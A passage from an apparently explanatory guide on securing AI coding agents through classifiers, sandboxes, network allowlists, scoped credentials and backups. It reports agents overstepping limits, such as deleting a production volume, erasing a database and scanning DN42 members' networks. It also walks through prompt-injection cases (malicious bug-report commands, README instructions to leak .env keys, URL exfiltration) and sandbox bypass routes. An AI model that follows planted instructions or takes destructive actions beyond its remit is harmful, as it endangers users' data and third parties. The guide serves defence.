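Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and added many rules, including one that blocks commands on a shared cluster if they go beyond what the user named. The current version may therefore do better on these tasks.

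A hobbyist can avoid much of this problem by naming the exact branch, job or folder in the request. "Delete my local branch `old-login`" is less ambiguous than "clean up my branches" for both the agent and the classifier.

### When the command doesn't show what it will do

A harmless-looking command can run harmful code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes generated files and rebuilds a project. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, which could be only the build folder or the source code and Git history. A person or classifier that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

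Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container that the agent works in, which has no internet access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which addresses it tried to contact.
3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

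Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run would also destroy a project file. With the usual check in Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Replacing that check with Caper reduced the share to 6.9%. The reduction was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Both versions used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge the commands, so these aren't the miss rates of Anthropic's classifier. But the comparison shows how much the model gains from seeing a command's effects. The extra work added about half a second to each approved command.

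Wu and colleagues designed the 102 tasks themselves, and the tasks suit Caper because all the damage happens inside the container. Caper can't preview the deletion of a remote database, because if it allowed the connection, the data would be gone before the model received the report.

Hobbyists can do something similar by hand. Many tools have a preview or "dry run" option that lists the planned changes, and running a command on a copy of the project shows what it does to local files. A preview is safe only if it has no access to live data, because even a command meant only to compare, such as `prisma migrate diff`, can change that data.

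### What the prompt injection tests show

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether planted text could make agents do something harmful, such as leaking private data. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026.

| Agent | Check on its actions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
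| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None (bypass mode) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None (Full Access) | 19.03% |

We can learn little about auto mode from these results, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. In Codex, Auto-review mode stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded under Full Access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the Codex result may be out of date. Trajectory Labs also supplied its own browser connection, which lacked the protections built into each company's browser extension.

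No successes in 720 attempts is a good result, but the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios. The test therefore can't rule out that up to about 4% of new scenarios would work, even if they came from the same source.

In a separate pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate on the whole collection fell from 12% to 7%. A determined attacker can therefore still get past the classifier sometimes.

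Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in the user's task. He prefers to keep the agent away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would protect the user even if the classifier were fooled.

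### Which actions a person should still approve

People pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that they read plans and feel free to refuse them. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in a plan, since many probably reject one because they want a different feature or approach.

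A plan covers only what the agent expects to do. The first option on Claude Code's approval screen normally accepts the plan and continues in auto mode, so the user may never see the later commands. An irreversible step needs a separate check when the agent reaches it.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and Wu and colleagues recommend human review for high-stakes actions even with Caper. For a hobbyist, these might include deleting a database or storage volume, force-pushing, publishing something and buying a service. They are rare enough that a prompt for each would be only a small interruption.

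In Claude Code, ask rules can add these prompts while auto mode handles the rest. For example, someone whose project uses Git, Prisma and Terraform, a tool for managing rented servers, could put this in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Bash(npx prisma migrate *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(terraform destroy *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

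The agent then needs permission to push code or run Prisma migration commands, and it can't run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the project has created. These patterns match only commands that begin with the listed text, so they supplement the classifier and don't replace a restricted key.

Unattended work needs a different rule because nobody is there to approve actions. Since version 2.1.302, unattended Claude Code runs with no chosen mode start in manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval, unless the user has approved it in advance. If a run refuses a deletion, the user can still do it later.

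Approval prompts need to make the consequences clear as well as appear less often, because the testers in Anthropic's study approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A prompt that names the live database and shows the number of tables at risk and the date of the last backup would be much harder to misread than a bare Prisma command. Requiring the user to type the database's name would also stop them from approving the deletion out of habit.

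## How much of the internet should an agent reach?

An agent's commands should start with no internet access. The user can open a connection to a package registry while the agent installs software, and a search tool can handle web research without giving the commands internet access. These limits still work if a person or classifier approves the wrong command, because a program can't send data over a connection it doesn't have.

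### What an open connection allows

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. Like many bug reports, this one includes a command and a request to run it and provide the output. The command also sends details of the project's latest commit to a stranger's server.

A program can leak data just by requesting a web address. The address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read that text in the server's log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that loading an image or previewing a link is enough to send such a request, and the user may not notice.

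An open connection also lets the agent download and run code from strangers. Some npm packages run scripts during `npm install`. Without a sandbox, those scripts can read the user's saved keys and send them anywhere, even if the model works as intended.

An agent can also harm other people, as one did to DN42 members when it planned hourly scans of their network. A network rule on the operator's computer would not have limited those scans, because they were going to run from rented servers. The agent only needed to reach AWS, and its operator had given it a key to do so.

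### Willison's rule about three abilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that one agent should not have all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

He reasons that a model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably use an instruction's source to determine whether to follow it.

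Suppose a coding agent can read a project's `.env` file, open a package's README and run `curl`, a program that sends web requests. An attacker could hide instructions in the README to send them the keys in `.env`. The theft fails if the agent can't read the keys, never opens the README or has no internet connection.

It's easy to combine all three by accident, especially with MCP servers. A tool that reads and sends email has all three by itself, since anyone can write to the inbox. Willison also describes a GitHub server that could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests. An attacker could plant instructions in an issue and have the agent publish private data in a pull request.

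In June 2025, Willison thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would follow planted instructions. The newest models resist them better, but some attacks still succeeded in the July 2026 tests. The rule matters most for people running small or cheap models.

The rule covers only data theft, so an agent that follows it can still do other kinds of damage. The PocketOS agent deleted a production volume without reading any planted text. An agent with no private data and no way to send anything out could still follow a malicious README and delete the project.

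### Four levels of access

An agent might run `npm install` to add a charting library to a small web app in one job and compare the backup policies of five hosting companies in another.

| Access | Installing the library | Comparing the companies |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Fails unless the packages are already on the machine | Works only with pages the user has saved |
| Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Works if the list includes every site the installation needs | Works on the listed sites, but can't follow links to others |
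| Cached pages or a search tool | Fails, because search returns text and can't install packages | Works, but may miss recent changes and pages behind a login |
| Open access | Works | Works |

These levels run roughly from strictest to loosest, although a cached search such as Codex's is stricter than an allowlist in one respect. The search doesn't fetch live pages, so the owner of a malicious page receives no request that could contain stolen data. The cached copy can still contain planted instructions, so OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

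An allowlist works better for installing packages than for research. The user can find out which sites a package needs, though OpenAI says this may take "some trial and error". A package may come from the npm registry but download an extra file from another site during installation, which then fails partway through if that site isn't on the allowlist. In research, the agent often doesn't know which pages it needs until it has read others.

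For web browsing, OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. An address with someone's private key added to the end wouldn't be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT would try another site or warn the user. OpenAI applies the same check in its Deep Research tool and its Atlas browser.

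### How an allowlist proxy works

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. When the agent runs `npm install` in Claude Code's sandbox, the connection goes through these steps:

1. The operating system removes the command's direct route to the internet. On Linux, the command gets a separate network with no outside connection. On a Mac, it can normally connect only to the proxy.
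2. Claude Code runs the proxy outside the sandbox and puts its address in environment variables, which npm reads.
3. npm asks the proxy to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`.
4. The proxy looks for that name in the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy either refuses the connection or waits for a decision, depending on the settings.
5. If the connection is allowed, the proxy passes the encrypted traffic back and forth without reading it.

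Step 1 is essential because a program can ignore the environment variables. *Networking*, part of Union.ai's documentation, warns that the platform's allowlist doesn't stop programs that bypass the proxy. For untrusted code, it recommends blocking the network completely and copying in any data the code needs before it runs.

Docker Sandboxes can also redirect traffic from programs that don't support proxies, such as the database clients that fail in Claude Code's sandbox. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, all outgoing TCP connections, the kind that web and database programs use, pass through a proxy on the host.

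The rules also have to cover traffic that doesn't look like web browsing. To find a website, a computer sends the site's name to a DNS server, and a program could hide data in that name. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) lists possible ways out, including a DNS server left available in an otherwise disconnected sandbox and an empty allowlist that the software treats as permission to connect anywhere.

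Tuttle was writing for Vercel, which offers sandboxes with these controls. But its new sandboxes have unrestricted access to the public internet by default, so by Tuttle's argument they start out incomplete.

The agent may have other tools that don't use the proxy. Claude Code's allowlist, like its sandbox, covers only shell commands, so it doesn't limit WebFetch, the built-in tool for opening web pages. But if the user permanently allows WebFetch to open a site, Claude Code also lets sandboxed commands connect to it.

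Codex users have to turn on the network and the proxy separately:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

The first setting alone gives commands unrestricted access. With both, they can reach only the npm registry.

### Why a permitted site can receive stolen data

An allowlist limits which sites an agent can reach, but it usually can't distinguish between accounts on those sites. A command that can connect to GitHub to download a library may also be able to send data to an attacker's GitHub account.

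Docker's presets show how hard it is to avoid such sites. Docker's *Local policy* lists three levels, and the user chooses one before running the first sandbox:

- **Open** allows all outgoing traffic.
- **Balanced**, the preselected option, blocks everything except a list of AI services, package registries, code hosts and common cloud services.
- **Locked Down** blocks everything, including the model's API, so an agent that uses a hosted model can't work until the user allows that address.

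The Balanced list includes Azure Blob Storage, where Microsoft's customers can store files. An attacker could rent storage there. A University of Cambridge guide still suggests starting with Balanced, and for most hobbyists this seems reasonable, because Locked Down requires them to find every address themselves. Someone who doesn't use Azure storage can block it and check the result:

```
sbx policy deny network "*.blob.core.windows.net"
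sbx policy check network test.blob.core.windows.net
```

Docker's rules apply to every sandbox on the machine unless the command includes `--sandbox` and a name. Without that option, permission for one project also applies to all the others.

Codex's cloud version lets the user restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads and makes it much harder to steal a large folder, but a short secret such as an API key still fits in the URL of a GET request.

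A proxy could instead permit one repository and refuse the rest of GitHub, but it would have to decrypt the traffic, because HTTPS encrypts the part of the address that identifies the repository. Programs in the sandbox would then have to trust the proxy's certificate. Without decryption, the proxy relies on the site name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program might use a permitted name to reach a different site.

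### Connecting only during set-up

Many jobs need the internet only at the beginning. A common approach is to install everything with the network on, then turn it off before the agent starts work. Codex's cloud version does this by default, and Tuttle recommends it for sandboxes in general. Vercel's users can change the network policy while a sandbox is running, so they don't have to restart it between the two phases.

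This pattern protects secrets from the agent but not necessarily from the packages. Codex's cloud version keeps the user's secrets available until set-up ends, so a malicious package could send them out before the agent starts. It's safer to configure only the secrets that installation requires.

A bad package stays installed after the network is turned off. Its code can run again when the agent tests the project, though it can't connect to anything. If the user later starts the app outside the sandbox, the package gets network access and the user's permissions.

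Some jobs don't divide into two phases. The agent may discover halfway through that it needs another library, or a test may call a live service. In auto mode with the sandbox on, Claude Code grants network access one command at a time. The agent lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews that list with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those sites, and only while it runs. This is much narrower than opening the network for a whole session, but it relies on the classifier's judgement.

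### Splitting a task with Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox whose rules can specify a site, a type of request and a path within the site. A rule could let an agent read one GitHub repository without letting it upload to another. For HTTPS, such rules again require a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. According to Vaughan, NVIDIA's OpenShell has similar rules and can also limit them to one program, such as `curl`.

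Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. Wang and Zheng's aim is to keep the stage that reads untrusted text off the network, and to keep that text away from any stage that has a connection. The comparison of hosting companies could work roughly like this:

1. An ordinary download program fetches the five companies' pages. It has a connection but no private files, and it doesn't follow instructions in the text.
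2. An agent reads the saved pages and writes the comparison. Its tools have no connection and can't open the user's other files.
3. The user reads the comparison before giving it to an agent that works on the real project.

If the agent in the second stage uses a hosted model, a trusted program outside the sandbox has to make the model calls.

Planted text can still do harm, because Sandlock controls what each stage can do but doesn't check what one stage passes to the next. A malicious instruction could end up in the comparison and reach the project's agent. Sandlock also enforces whatever division the developer chose, so the split doesn't help if the developer gives the second stage both a network connection and private files.

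Wang and Zheng measured how much Sandlock slows programs down on one Linux workstation. Starting a command through Sandlock took about 5 milliseconds longer than without a sandbox, and starting it through Docker took about 44 times as long as through Sandlock. For an agent that runs 500 commands, each in a fresh sandbox, the delay adds up to about 2.5 seconds with Sandlock and more than two minutes with Docker. The gap is smaller in ordinary use, because people usually keep one container open for a whole session.

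Sandlock's network checks raised the time for a short exchange of messages from about 20 microseconds to 55. This delay is negligible for an agent, since a call to a model takes at least a tenth of a second. Sandlock's developers, Wang and Zheng, also ran ten simple tests of whether it blocked forbidden actions and allowed permitted ones. It passed all ten, but they did not report any attempts to break out of the sandbox. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later, so not everyone can use it.

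### The user's machine, home network and cloud server

Local addresses need stricter rules than the public internet because services there often trust anyone who can connect. A test database on a laptop may have no password, and a home router has a settings page. Seznam, whose container set-up for agents allows internet access, blocks the last three groups in this table:

| Addresses | What an agent might find there |
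|---|---|
| `localhost` and 127.x.x.x | Databases, debuggers and other services on the same machine |
| 10.x.x.x, 172.16–31.x.x and 192.168.x.x | Home routers, office computers and private cloud networks |
| 169.254.x.x | Cloud metadata services |
| 100.64–127.x.x | Devices on a private Tailscale network, among others |

A metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, gives a cloud server information about itself, which can include temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. An ordinary laptop has no such service, so moving an agent to a cloud server to protect a laptop may expose these credentials to the agent.

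A list of permitted names isn't enough to protect these services, because an outside name can point to a local address. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has blocked connections to a permitted name if it leads only to the user's own machine or a metadata address. It still allows connections to private networks such as 10.x.x.x if the name is on the list. Codex's proxy blocks those too unless the user makes an exception.

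An attacker can also change where a domain name points after the proxy has checked it. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Sandlock looks up each name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps using the same address. This prevents the switch, though a long run could lose access to a legitimate site that moves to a new address.

Many projects need a local database for their tests. On a Mac, the `allowLocalBinding` setting in Claude Code lets commands reach one, but it also opens every other service on `localhost`. On Linux, that setting has no effect, and Anthropic's alternative is to run the command outside the sandbox.

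It's usually better to start a test database inside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command can connect to a server it started itself, and an agent in a Docker Sandbox can run the database in a container there. The agent then doesn't need access to any outside database, including a live one it might mistake for a disposable copy.

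## Which credentials should an agent hold, and how can its damage be undone?

An agent should hold keys only for the resource its job needs. Those keys should be read-only unless the job requires writing, and they should expire soon after the job ends. The user should also keep a backup that none of the agent's keys can delete. A remote service does whatever a valid key allows, so a sandbox on the user's laptop can't protect remote data once the agent has both a key and a connection.

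### Why a sandbox doesn't protect a remote database

Suppose a project's `.env` file holds the address and password of a live database, and the user has allowed connections to that address because the project needs them. An agent could then delete customer records without leaving its sandbox:

1. A command reads the password from the project folder.
2. It connects to the database server through the permitted address.
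3. The server checks the password and accepts it.
4. The command sends `DROP TABLE customers`, and the server deletes the table.

The sandbox would have stopped the same agent from deleting the user's documents. It couldn't protect the table, because the table is on another company's server, which can't distinguish the agent's requests from its owner's.

Agents can often reach keys because people set up their tools that way. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys as unencrypted environment variables. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a login system that can issue limited, expiring tokens. In 2025, attackers used malicious versions of the Nx programming package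 to steal 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help find them.

### Five ways to limit a key, easiest first

Keeping production keys out of the agent's reach takes the least work. PocketOS, for example, could have kept its Railway token in a password manager. The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code let commands read most of the disk by default, so moving a key to another folder isn't enough. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists other files to check, including `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.docker/config.json` and `.npmrc`.

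A separate account for the agent takes more work to set up, but on AWS it limits what the agent can delete as well as what it can buy. A key from the agent's account can't reach a database in the main account unless someone grants it access. But AWS normally combines both accounts' charges into one bill, so the separate account still needs a spending limit.

The next step is a key for one resource, with permission only to read. Supabase offers an MCP server that lets agents query a database, and by default its tools can run any SQL command. Adding this to the server's address restricts it to one project and runs every query as a database user that can't make changes:

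```
?project_ref=abc123&read_only=true
```

Supabase advises against connecting its MCP server to production and recommends read-only mode for anyone who must use real data, although an agent with read-only access can still leak everything it can read. Both precautions cover only the MCP connection. The agent that erased a hobbyist's database in July connected through Prisma with the database's connection string, so the hobbyist would also have needed to use a restricted database user in that string.

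On GitHub, a fine-grained token can be limited to selected repositories, with separate permissions for reading and writing, while an older "classic" token covers every repository its owner can reach. Some open-source work still needs a classic token, because fine-grained ones can't yet contribute to public repositories where the user isn't a member. Short-lived keys reduce the damage if a key is stolen or forgotten. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a link that pre-fills the form for a fine-grained token sets it to expire after 30 days by default, and can set as little as one day. Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made while the key is valid, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

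A proxy that adds the key to each request takes the most effort, though Docker Sandboxes includes one. LangChain, which sells a similar service, argues that an agent needs "the effect of the credential", which doesn't require possessing it. This command asks for a GitHub token and saves it on the host for one sandbox:

```
sbx secret set github --sandbox my-sandbox
```

The agent receives only a placeholder for the GitHub token. When it sends GitHub an HTTPS request, the proxy on the host puts the real token in the request's header. In a test published by DZone, an agent made authenticated requests throughout a session while a search of its environment variables found no key.

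Users can easily give this proxy too powerful a token. Docker's *Manage credentials* suggests fetching the one that GitHub's command-line program uses, which may give access to far more than the job needs. Pasting in a fine-grained token is safer. By default, Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that signs requests with their SSH keys, although newer sandbox configurations have to request this. Commands in the sandbox can't copy the keys but may be able to use them to change any repository they give access to. Turning off `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` and restarting Docker's sandbox service prevents this.

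The proxy doesn't help with an ordinary Postgres connection either, because it adds keys only to the headers of web requests. The database password still has to be inside the sandbox, so it should belong to a test database or a restricted user.

### A hidden key can still delete things

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a key proxy made by their own company, Corvic AI. The proxy passed all 16 security checks. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated GitHub request but couldn't find the key in its environment or in the usual files. The key also didn't appear in requests to three sites that send back whatever they receive. The test was small and didn't cover redirects or an attack on a permitted site.

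Kenney and colleagues also rated eight risks before and after adding the proxy, on a scale up to 25. The risk from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are their judgement, but the smaller drop makes sense because hiding a key doesn't narrow what it allows.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent a short list of actions instead. A trusted program on the user's machine holds the key and carries out only those actions. For PocketOS, the list could have included adding a domain but not deleting a volume. Jin, Guo and Cheung have built a prototype and planned tests of whether it resists prompt injection and misuse.

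### Permission that outlasts its purpose

An agent may need a resource for only one step but keep access to it for the rest of the run. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives that name to temporary access that outlasts the reason for granting it. The PocketOS token, which stayed on the disk after the domain work it was made for, was a similar problem on a longer timescale.

Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, grants and removes permissions during a run. In one example, an agent is adding a timeout setting to a program:

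1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py` and its tests.
2. It asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the task and grants a temporary permission.
3. The agent edits the file, and PORTICO runs the tests.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the permission. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO relies on events it can check, such as a test result or a person's approval, so an agent can't extend its access by claiming it needs more time or end a step by saying it has finished.

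In ten runs, PORTICO blocked every attempt to reread a file after access had ended. A comparison system that granted the same permissions but never cancelled them allowed all ten attempts, and both systems completed every task. In a separate check, PORTICO blocked all six attempts to write with an old permission, and the comparison system allowed them. These results confirm that cancellation works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own, because the tests were built to make it try.

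The restrictions also stopped some legitimate work. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) with PORTICO and 180 (97%) with a fixed allowlist. They completed only 21% with a version of PORTICO that never granted extra access. In 42 other runs on real projects, agents completed all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task but only 31 with PORTICO, partly because it ended some permissions too early.

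PORTICO controls only tool calls that pass through it, and someone has to write the rules for each task. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. A hobbyist can get much of the benefit by hand, for example by creating a GitHub token for one push and revoking it as soon as the push succeeds.

### The agency that lost $14,000 in a day

The three-person agency with the $14,000 bill had reused permanent AWS keys for its chatbot and left them on a rented server, where the thieves found them. A solutions architect quoted by InfoQ says a thief can run up thousands of dollars of usage on a stolen AI key almost instantly, while with other stolen cloud keys the thief has to set up machines first.

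Two defaults, full access to Bedrock and automatic access to every model, made the theft worse. Full access comes from a ready-made set of permissions that someone normally has to attach to an account, so it's a default mainly in the sense that it's the easiest choice. Customers previously had to enable each model by hand, according to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*.

AWS widened the Full Access policy on 7 October 2025 and made access to all models automatic on 15 October, according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. It still requires customers to submit a one-time form before they first use an Anthropic model. The agency was building its chatbot on Anthropic's Haiku, so it had probably submitted the form already.

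AWS publishes a sample policy that restricts a key to one named model. InfoQ also recommends IAM roles, which give a server temporary credentials and replace them automatically. Stolen credentials would soon stop working, although an attacker who still controlled the server could keep collecting new ones.

A key can also become more powerful after its owner creates it. KPMG cites news reports of a Google Cloud default that can give old keys for services such as Maps access to Gemini. Developers often publish Maps keys in web pages, where visitors can read them, so a key that was fairly harmless when published may later let a stranger run up a large bill. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose Google Cloud key was allegedly stolen in February. Their AI bill, normally $180 a month, reached $82,000 in two days.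 Deleting unused keys is therefore worthwhile, even if they once seemed unimportant.

### Getting files and databases back

Git can restore any file the user has committed. It doesn't save uncommitted work or ignored files, which often include `.env`, uploaded images and local databases. A deletion can also destroy the Git history, as happened to the project that lost 48,000 files. Pushing to GitHub before a run keeps a copy elsewhere, provided the agent has no key that can overwrite it.

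A disk snapshot includes files that Git ignores. On a Mac, `tmutil localsnapshot` usually takes one within seconds. macOS normally deletes these snapshots after about a day, and they are stored on the same disk as the originals, so they are useful for quick recovery after a bad run but don't replace a backup.

Working on a copy avoids most local recovery problems. This command makes a second copy of a project for the agent:

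```
git clone ~/projects/app ~/projects/app-agent
```

The copy contains only committed files, so an ignored `.env` file stays behind. The user then has to supply test settings and can leave out the production password. If the agent's sandbox can write only to the copy, the original is safe. Anthropic describes another option, an overlay filesystem, which stores changes in a separate layer that the user can inspect and then apply or discard. Similarly, Supabase's paid plans offer development branches of a database, where an agent can test changes.

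Delayed deletion protects data that has to stay live. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also delays deleting the attached backups, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Two days is short for a side project, because if an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and its owner next checks the project on Monday, it will be too late to undo the deletion.

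Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder in a service for building image-recognition models. The folder also covers deletions made through the API and command line. But users can empty it immediately, so an agent with permission to do that could make its deletions permanent.

A backup should be in a different account, and it's safer for a scheduled job in that account to fetch the data than for the laptop to upload it. Uploading requires a key on the laptop, where an agent may find it. If the job fetches the data with its own read-only key, the agent has no key to the backups and the job can't change the database.

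Old backups are useful because some damage goes unnoticed at first. According to Railway's *Backups*, the platform keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup will contain the damage, so it makes sense to turn on the weekly schedule too.

### A restore test that takes an hour

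A backup may be incomplete or unreadable, and its owner may find out only after losing the original. A small team with a modest Postgres database can check one like this:

1. **Minutes 0 to 5.** Write down the number of rows in an important table and the date of its newest record.
2. **Minutes 5 to 15.** Fetch the latest backup from the backup account, without using any file or password on the computer where the agent runs.
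3. **Minutes 15 to 35.** Restore it into a new, empty database on a test machine:

```
createdb restore_test
pg_restore --no-owner --dbname=restore_test backup.dump
psql restore_test -c "SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM orders;"
```

4. **Minutes 35 to 50.** Compare the results with the notes. Start a test copy of the app with email and payments switched off, log in, and open an uploaded file. Many apps store uploads outside the database, so a database backup may not include them.
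5. **Minutes 50 to 55.** Put a dummy file beside the backups and try to delete it with each of the agent's keys. Every attempt should fail.
6. **Minutes 55 to 60.** Record how long the restore took and how old the newest record was, then delete the test database.

If the newest record is 23 hours old, a real loss could erase nearly a day of work. It also helps to know before an emergency if the restore takes more than an hour.

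Practising with the Restore button on a live Railway database is risky because Railway can restore its volume backups only into the same project and environment, and restoring one removes any newer backups. An exported copy, such as the `backup.dump` file in the example, avoids both problems.

### What nobody can undo

Some actions affect people or companies outside the user's control, and no backup can reverse them:

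| Action | What the user can still do | What to set up beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Send a correction | Let the agent write drafts but give it no permission to send |
| Publishing private data or a key | Remove it and replace the key, though copies may remain | Give the agent no permission to publish |
| Spending money | Ask for a refund | A hard cap, or a prepaid balance with automatic top-up off |

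Hiding a published key doesn't cancel it. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. Refunds are uncertain. AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill by more than two-thirds, but the developers in Mexico said Google had offered them no adjustment.

Restoring a database can cause an app to repeat an irreversible action. Yesterday's backup has no record of the emails or payments the app sent today, so the app may send them again when it restarts. The owner should pause emails and payments before restoring, and check the email and payment providers' records before turning them back on.

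## Do strict defaults get switched off?

Anthropic's usage figures for Claude Code leave little doubt that people often switch off a default that makes them approve every action. Those figures cover approval prompts, though, and there is little public data on how often people turn off a sandbox, which interrupts them much less if it lets ordinary work through. Earlier changes to defaults in databases and cloud storage suggest that a safer default can reduce exposure, though slowly and mainly among new users.

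### What users did with Claude Code's prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users before it ran a command. In June, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written their own rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

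Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node. Allowing Python gives away almost as much as allowing everything, because this command matches the rule and deletes a home folder without using `rm`:

```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/me')"
```

UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 22.2% allowed `rm`, 21.3% allowed `curl`, and only 1.1% contained a deny rule. The Python share is well below Anthropic's 43%, perhaps because each file covers only one project. UpGuard also notes that when a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to add a rule that may cover a command with any arguments. Some users therefore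 got a broad rule by accepting a suggestion.

Anthropic's example dev container is designed for running an agent without approvals, so some people in bypass mode had their agent in a container. Anthropic's figures therefore don't show that a quarter of sessions had no protection. The 62% also includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" for something harmless, such as running tests.

People approve everything automatically more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interpreted this as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Experienced users also interrupt a running agent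 more often, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, so some have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which doesn't help when they leave the agent running overnight.

The damage this causes is harder to estimate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval in 80 of 290 incident reports, or 28%. A similar share of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, so the figure doesn't show that bypass mode is riskier, although the two shares come from different samples. In 31 reports, the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

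### What restrictions cost in finished work

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, had included a block by the auto mode classifier. This figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from mistakes, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 25 ordinary actions and no dangerous ones would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

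Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not be the cause, because it was optional and the people who chose it may already have been more productive. For example, one Gusto engineer who uses it every day had started 2,425 sessions since December, roughly ten a day, and would probably submit more changes than most colleagues in any mode. The number of pull requests can also rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

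Some of the difference may still be real, since an agent waiting for approval isn't working. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This measures how rarely Claude stops, not how much useful work it finishes.

Anthropic says that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, so someone who would have answered 50 would answer eight. The restriction made the tool less annoying because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. But the figure doesn't include time lost when a legitimate command fails in the sandbox.

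### What a fixed token budget costs

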